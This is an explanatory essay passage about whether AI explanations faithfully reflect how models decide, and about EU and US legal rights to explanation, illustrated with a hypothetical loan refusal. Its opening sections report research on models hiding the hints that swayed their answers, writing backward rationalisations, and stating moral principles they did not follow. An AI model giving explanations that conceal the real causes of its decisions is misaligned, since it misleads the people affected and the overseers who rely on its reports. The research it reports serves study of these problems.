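### Planting a hint

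The most common test of faithfulness plants a hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. A second model reads the reasoning in those cases and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

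The hint is the only thing that changed, so it very probably caused the switch. If the model's stated reasoning gives only other grounds for the answer, it leaves out that cause.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a series of worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, even in detailed arguments for a wrong answer.

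Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so greater detail did not indicate that an explanation was honest.

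Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The best model reached 89.9% and the worst 39.7%, with no clear relation to size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint that changed the answer | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
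| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| a data tag marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| this answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge ordinary social pressure. If Ana's file contains a note from a branch manager who is inclined to refuse her, the note could sway the model while its reasoning mentions only her debts.

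The rise from 39% to 69.7% does not show that models became more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% when Young retested it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test counted more things as an acknowledgement. Classifying the same 10,276 cases another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparing kinds of hint is probably more informative than any single rate.

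Most people affected by a decision would see only the final answer, which reveals less about what influenced the model than the reasoning before it does. Young used a rough keyword search and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The bank might therefore hold a reasoning text that mentions the manager's note but leave the note out of its letter to Ana.

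Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned planted hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The 99.4% figure may partly reflect a tendency to agree, because models told in advance to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

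### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test mistakes an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A network does an enormous number of calculations at once, so any short text about them has to leave some out. The steps that the text does mention may still have affected the answer.

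To check this, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it all with three dots. If the answer then changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint. So some of the reasoning helped produce the answer even though it left out the hint.

They also let models answer each question many times. If n attempts followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

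1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the hint about a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and for other types of hint extra attempts hardly helped.

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because if all the questions were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would have an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Ana receives only one letter. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the letter false, but a letter that omits the manager's note leaves out what she would most want to dispute.

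The same model can also give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation instead of relying on a single run. If the model would approve Ana's application on three runs out of ten, her debts cannot fully explain why it rejected her on this one.

### Describing school arithmetic

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described research that followed how groups of internal features affect one another on the way to an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some features did something like looking up the rough result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others carried out the addition. Asked how it had got the answer, the model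 described adding the digits in columns and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues point out that this account leaves out the lookup.

The account is a good description of how people add, which the model could have learned from any arithmetic textbook. It also shows that the answer is 95. It is therefore an adequate justification of the answer but a poor explanation of how the model reached it.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The written steps therefore neither described the process nor supported the answer. Two traced examples are too few to show how common this is.

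### Whether explanations predict what a model does

An explanation can leave out a lot and still tell people what to expect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as

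(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The cases included predictions of illness, income and whether employees would resign, which are much closer to Ana's loan than exam questions with planted hints are.

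This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information. But even the best ones achieved just over a third of the possible improvement, and 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding prejudice in these cases. When models predicted incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people differed in education, but differences in sex or race had no such effect. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

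There were exceptions, such as a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The men died in both cases, so the model cannot have based its choices on the stated principle.

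Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from real conversations in which a model did something odd, then edit the prompt to see what makes the behaviour stop. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They also found cases in which a model's reasoning did not reveal the cause of its behaviour, so unfaithful reasoning occurs even without artificial hints.

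Models can learn to predict the results of such experiments on themselves. After training on many examples, two models became much better at judging whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, including in types of test not covered in training. They did about as well as a stronger model that saw only the conversation. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models make predictions, but they often contained specific false claims, which misled strong models.

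### Reports about a model's own processing

If models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, their explanations deserve some extra weight. As of 2026, the evidence on whether they have such information was mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation of its own decision made its behaviour easier to predict than an explanation by another model that had made the same decision, even if the other model was stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models on experiments about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

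These results are compatible, because a model may start out with useful information about its own habits that another model can learn from enough examples. The small models may also have less access to their own workings than the large ones that Mayne and colleagues included. Either way, the bank cannot assume that its language model is the best source for why it refused Ana.

Other researchers test more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a pattern associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the numbers inside a Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes describe the concept, and that it described the capital-letters pattern as "overly intense" and high in volume.

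In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that such a model may be detecting only that something is odd. Lindsey's trials could not rule this out, because the only odd trials were those in which the researchers had altered the model's internal numbers. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four models with public weights often reported tampering in these trials too, despite instructions to distinguish tampering from the effect of the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that language models monitor their own states.

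*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its experiments changed a model's internal state without changing the visible text, and identified internal components that influence whether and where the model reports the change. At least some of the model's reports therefore depend on its internal state. But a model that can detect such a change may not know why it refused a loan.

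### Moral advice that people prefer

This evidence doesn't show whether the reasons models give are good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times column *The Ethicist*. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

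These ratings measure how good the advice seems to people who may have no training in ethics. Fluent writing can raise them, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains a similar result from an earlier study. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also urged caution about such findings. Still, the result is good evidence that language models can produce reasons that people accept.

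*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates language models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas against 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or to weigh two duties against each other. Each has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning satisfies.

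On average, 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The best model satisfied 65.1% of the weighing criteria. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely too much on a tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, but better results in mathematics alone would not show that their moral reasoning has improved.

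### The same dilemma in different words

Someone who follows a moral principle should apply it to the same facts however they are described. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each dilemma in several ways, and two people checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict. Four other models then judged who was at fault.

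Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the story stayed the same. But telling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

In one story, a man questions whether his girlfriend should drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four changed their verdict to blame him. A person might also think worse of someone who seems so sure of himself, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake. A change that comes only from retelling the same events in the third person is harder to defend.

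When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of their verdicts changed. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, and can at best describe a decision already made. The size of the effect suggests that writing the explanation first can change the decision, though the new instructions may have had some effect of their own. Even models designed to reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

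Changes in wording can also affect what models do when they act on someone's behalf. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems had an opportunity for insider trading. The researchers varied names, formatting and phrasing but kept the moral facts the same, and ran each version 300 times. The decisions of one model, DeepSeek V3.1, shifted by up to 70.7 percentage points between versions. Some other models were stable, but this may be because they had firm principles or only because they recognised a well-known test.

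*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also depend on how vivid a story is and how an outcome is framed. But when a model's verdict changes depending on who narrates the case, at least one of its explanations is incomplete. If the bank's model would have approved Ana's loan had her covering letter been written in the third person, her debts are not the whole reason for the refusal.

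### Arguing for either side

A rationalisation is a set of reasons that someone finds for a conclusion they reached on other grounds. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) compares some written reasoning to a press release issued after the decision. A capable model can often solve a problem internally and then write a plausible account of how it did so. Training makes this worse by rewarding reasons that human evaluators like, whether or not those reasons describe what happened.

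Language models are also good at arguing for whatever conclusion they are given. In a separate part of *MoReBench*, models had to reason according to one of five moral theories. They met about 66% of the experts' criteria for Kantian ethics and 65% for utilitarianism, two theories that often lead to different decisions. A system that can defend a refusal on Kantian grounds and an approval on utilitarian grounds can give respectable reasons for almost any decision.

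A good argument is weaker evidence that a decision was right when whoever wrote it could argue almost as well for a wrong one. Suppose half of a bank's refusals are right. A loan officer can write a convincing letter for 90% of the right refusals but only 30% of the wrong ones, because she runs out of things to say. A customer who receives a convincing letter from her can be 75% sure that the refusal was right. If a language model can write a convincing letter for 95% of the right refusals and 90% of the wrong ones, a convincing letter raises that probability only from 50% to about 51%.

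Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody has to treat the letter as evidence of anything, because people can judge the reasons themselves. Unlike an explanation, a justification doesn't have to describe faithfully how the decision was made. It only has to be sound, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. A barrister's argument may be sound even if she doesn't believe it, and column addition proves that 36 and 59 make 95 whatever went on inside the model. Ana can check whether her repayments take up as much of her wages as the letter says, and ask whether that is a good reason to refuse someone.

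The reply is correct, but sound reasons seldom settle an ethical question as arithmetic settles a sum. *MoReBench* asked experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas. The arguments scored 0.53 for one side and 0.55 for the other, which is no real difference. This shows that the scoring is fair to both sides, but it also means that readers cannot use a high score for reasoning to decide which conclusion to accept. A reader who sees only the argument for refusing Ana may miss an equally good argument for lending to her, which the same model could also write.

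A reader can also judge an argument only by the facts it contains. If the model left out Ana's job offer, the letter's reasoning might be flawless and its conclusion still wrong. Ana would notice that omission because she knows about the offer, but she couldn't tell if the letter also left out that the bank lends to other people with the same level of debt.

GPT-5.2's answers about the car show why such comparisons matter. Someone who read only the first answer might reasonably accept the principle of not taking active measures. The second answer shows that the model was not applying that principle, though it does not refute the principle itself. If the model had been making real decisions, the principle could not have justified the model's practice of letting the men die each time.

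Unlike a judge's written reasons, the reason in a language model's letter does not bind later decisions unless the bank makes it do so. The bank could turn the reason into a rule, such as refusing anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of their wages, and apply it to every applicant. It would then not matter that the reason began as a rationalisation, because the rule would decide the cases, and Ana could dispute the rule or show that she was below the limit.

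## Do legal rights to explanation help people contest decisions?

Ana can dispute a rule about her repayments only if the bank has to tell her about it. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that automates its lending will often rely on the contract or on consent. It must then let Ana bring in a member of staff, give her point of view and contest the decision.

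Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which guides courts but is not binding on its own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that no such right existed. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since ruled that Article 15(1)(h) does give people a right to an explanation.

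### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU dealt with a possible loophole in 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had not made a decision, because the lender had refused the loan. If SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the lender didn't know how it had been calculated.

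The CJEU rejected the argument. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the ruling, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with someone.

It is still unclear how heavily a company must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. If a lender turns down 98 of every 100 people below a certain score, the score in effect determines the outcome. That is much less obvious if the lender's staff read each file and turn down 60 of the 100. Buijsman's health insurer would probably fall outside Article 22, because its employees assess every doubtful claim without help from the program. That seems right, since an employee can explain each rejection.

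### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling was final, but the agency told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided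 that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard CK's new case noticed that she had been told her credit standing was very good, even though the phone company had refused her because the agency judged that she could not afford €10 a month. The agency therefore seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. If so, the explanation was unfaithful in a very ordinary way, and the problem may have had nothing to do with deep learning.

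The Vienna court asked the CJEU what explanation the agency had to give CK. In February 2025 the CJEU answered that someone in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the agency had produced two different results, it had to explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

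The explanation must also be short and clear. It is not enough for a company to hand over a complicated formula or describe every step of the calculation. Suppose CK's score came from a formula with 30 terms. She could check the arithmetic and still not see whether her age, her address or something else had determined the result. The CJEU added that a company cannot escape the duty by saying its system is too complex. It also said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

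The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. Even a bank that uses a deep network can provide this kind of counterfactual explanation. But the CJEU also held that the right to an explanation is mainly meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, and counterfactual explanations are less suited to that purpose than the ruling implies.

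### Who may see a trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or data about other people, must give the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

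An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more than a short explanation, including the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted as the same. He also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the agency had treated her like everyone else. Under the CJEU's ruling, a judge would look at such a list first and might show her only part of it. This protects the other people on the list, but it means CK depends on the judge having enough time and expertise to do the checking for her.

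Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think regulators should be more sceptical about secrecy. A company may say it is protecting its investment, or preventing applicants from gaming the system, when it is really hiding bias or careless design. They point out that a company can publish its error rates without revealing its method or helping anyone to cheat. If the errors are much more common for one group, or mostly go in one direction, Cofone and Strandburg want the law to presume that the company must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.

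This proposal would work well where someone can later establish the truth. Suppose a welfare office's program wrongly accuses 9% of honest casual workers of having been overpaid, but only 1% of honest people in steady jobs. The office could easily publish those figures, but would find it hard to defend them. The proposal would help CK less, because nobody knows whether the people phone companies turned away would have paid their bills.

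### Decisions that a person makes with a program's help

Article 22 covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and scores that others rely on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right exists even if a person was involved. If a loan officer looked at Ana's score and then refused her, Ana could ask what part the score had played.

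The right applies to systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, hiring, welfare benefits and parts of criminal justice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to explanation. Ana would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR if her refusal were fully automated.

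People may not yet be able to use Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended timetable, *Entry into Force and Application*, does not list Article 86 among its exceptions, so the article formally seems to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that define which of these systems are high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no lending system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

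The July amendments did not change the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed amending it in a separate package in November 2025, as Agent Liability EU describes. The draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to contest such decisions.

### Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, although lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. People who want to challenge a secret score used by the government usually have to argue that it violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Two courts that considered this argument reached very different results.

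In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee the police. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

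The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence. It also required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it rates members of minorities as risky too often.

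These warnings probably don't help defendants much. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for some groups still doesn't know whether it is too high for the defendant in front of her, or by how much. Checking the inputs is more useful, because a defendant can point out that an arrest on his record was someone else's. But he can't show that the program gives arrests too much weight if nobody will tell him what that weight is.

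In the Houston case, the school district used low scores from a program called EVAAS as a reason to end teachers' contracts. The program, which the district bought from the software company SAS, compared pupils' test results with predictions based on their earlier results. If a class was expected to average 70 and averaged 66, the shortfall could count against the teacher, though the real calculation was far more complicated. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, so neither the district nor the teachers could check whether a score was correct.

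Mistakes were also hard to correct, because each teacher's score depended on data about many others. Changing one score would have meant rerunning the whole analysis and perhaps changing everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, since the constitution allows governments to use quite crude measures. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

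The cases differ partly because the Houston scores could lead more or less directly to teachers losing their jobs, whereas COMPAS was supposedly one factor among several. The courts also differed on what people should be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could read his own answers. The teachers could have read their pupils' results, but the Houston judge thought they also needed to be able to check what the program did with those results.

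Neither court made a company publish its method. The Houston judge thought SAS could keep its trade secrets as long as the district stopped using them to fire teachers. That approach protected the teachers better than the warnings protect defendants in Wisconsin, although the teachers never received an explanation. But the Houston ruling is a weaker precedent, because it came from a trial court and the case later settled.

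### Improving your chances or showing a mistake

The CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data would mostly help people who want to apply again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls this recourse and distinguishes it from contestation, giving someone grounds to demand that an organisation withdraw or review a past decision. Recourse and contestation both differ from justifying the use of the model on everyone.

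| Purpose | Ana's question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| justification | Should the bank use this model at all? | tests of its accuracy and fairness |
| recourse | What should I change before I apply again? | a change she can make, such as paying off €4,000 of debt |
| contestation | Was the refusal a mistake? | signs of an error, or of a fact the bank may not use |

A person looking for recourse assumes that the decision was acceptable and that the organisation wants to help, whereas someone contesting a decision assumes that it may be wrong, and the organisation may prefer that she never finds out. Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, but many grounds for contesting a decision concern things they can't, such as race or age.

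In one example from the paper, a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. A program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might return only the extra year. The employer would then be telling Kenji the truth, but sending him away to work for another year when he had grounds for a discrimination complaint. The paper argues that Kenji should be able to rely on the fact about race even if it is not the smallest change.

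Checking for discrimination takes more than one such statement. Suppose a model rejects a woman who is not white. Changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference, but the model might accept a white man with the same qualifications. With n characteristics that each have two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is three for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which results to reveal can easily leave out the damaging ones.

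Counterfactuals are also a slow way to find errors in the data. In another of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are supposedly too high for her income. Suppose her debt payments take up 31% of her income, the bank's limit is 40%, and a clerk has entered 48%. She will notice the mistake at once if the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan with a figure below 40%, but if it mentions only that a deposit €20,000 larger would have been enough, she may spend years saving. The bank could avoid this by asking her to check its record before it decides. The GDPR already gives people access to their own data, and for someone like Aisha this may be more useful than an explanation.

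Sometimes the data are correct and the model is usually right, but the pattern it learned does not fit the person. The paper describes a hypothetical hospital program that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates Yaojun as high risk because he is a vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. Telling him that he would have been rated low risk if he ate meat helps him only if he knows why the program's makers would expect vegans to be tired and why that reason does not apply to him. Many patients would need a doctor to explain this.

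The paper argues that information helps people contest a decision if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. If they had to prove the error, the right would be of little use in lending, because Ana cannot prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received. But she can show that the bank left out her job offer, and a loan officer can then reconsider her case.

### How people judge explanations they receive

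These arguments concern what people could do with an explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of whether a decision is fair. In one of their scenarios, a computer denies a 35-year-old driver called Sarah the cheapest car insurance. Participants might read any of these explanations:

- how much each fact about Sarah counted for or against her
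- what would have had to be different for her to get the cheapest rate
- a description of a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year
- figures for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation

In the first study, 19 people in a British city thought aloud about 15 cases of this kind, including some about loans, promotions, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Some objected to any use of statistics about other people, much as Pereira does. One participant said a similar employee's failure did not show that the next one would fail, because other things might have contributed to that failure. Participants tended to find refusals more acceptable when the person could reasonably have done something differently. They saw little use in figures about demographic groups, since nobody can act on such figures.

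Binns and colleagues then ran two studies online. In one, they divided 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw a single kind of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made hardly any difference to whether people thought the decisions were fair or deserved. In the other study, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same refusal. The differences were clear, and the description of a similar customer did worst, especially compared with the explanation of what would have had to be different.

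An applicant usually gets one letter from one company, so the larger study is probably closer to real life. If so, companies may be able to choose the kind of explanation that suits them without many people noticing what the other kinds would have included.

People who said they understood how a decision was made also tended to think that it was fair and that the person deserved it. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Fair procedures may be easier to understand, or feeling that they understand may make people less critical. Binns and colleagues had made up the explanations, with no model behind them, so the participants could only feel that they understood. The participants also had nothing at stake, and someone who had really lost a promotion might have read the explanation much more suspiciously.

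### Loan officers who would rather not know

Explanations can also protect people if the staff who make decisions read them and notice a problem. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether decision-makers want to read the explanations. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans. They chose between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. Others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, which gave them a small stake in the lender's profit.

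*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the ratings and less interested in the explanations than the others were. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the difference between the groups in avoiding explanations at 8.8 percentage points. That difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the information about race and gender with arbitrary details, so participants were apparently not avoiding explanations just to read less.

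The loan officers had a reason to avoid the explanations. Those who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, which could cost them their bonus. Those who didn't look could follow the AI's recommendation with a clear conscience. Other participants, who could impose penalties, took 13.3% of the earnings of profit-motivated loan officers who accepted biased recommendations, and their penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to see the explanations.

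In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when fairness was not an issue. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if being out of work was the reason, the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when someone took them through the logic.

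The loan officers in the experiments had very little at stake, whereas real bank staff have larger bonuses and auditors to worry about, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in a bank. But the experiments are a good reason to give Ana the right to an explanation instead of relying on the bank's staff to look at one. She has an interest in finding the mistake, and a legal request forces the bank to produce an explanation it might prefer not to see.

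### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Even when people read an explanation, it can mislead them. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on research into narrative explanations. People who received them were less likely to reject an AI's advice when it was wrong, apparently because they read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. The fluent letters that language models write are explanations of this kind.

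Older experiments had similar results. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions and judge the tone of reviews with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. In the same year Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Participants who could see exactly how a simple model calculated its estimates became better at predicting those estimates but were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much to look at.

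Explanations did help in experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. Their 731 participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, for example by drawing the path so that people could see if it ran through a wall, people relied less on wrong suggestions. When checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

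This fits the legal cases fairly well. Aisha can quickly check a figure for her own debts, but a teacher in Houston could not have checked her score even if she had spent a year trying. A right to explanation is therefore most likely to reveal mistakes if it gives people statements they can check against what they already know.

The trials mostly involve people who receive advice and are not disputing it. Someone refused by a bank has a stronger motive to look for mistakes and knows more about her own life, so explanations may help her more. But they may also persuade her to give up. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) found that explanations made the public more willing to accept algorithms, mainly by improving attitudes towards the systems and much less by changing beliefs about them. A company that wants fewer complaints could consider this a success even if its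 decisions were no better.

None of these studies measured whether explanations get more wrong decisions corrected. A welfare office could find out by sending a full explanation to a random half of the people it refuses and the usual short notice to the rest. Independent staff would then need to review a sample of cases from both groups, including cases where the person did not appeal. The review would show whether a fall in appeals came mostly from people with no case, which would be welcome, or included many who had been wrongly refused.

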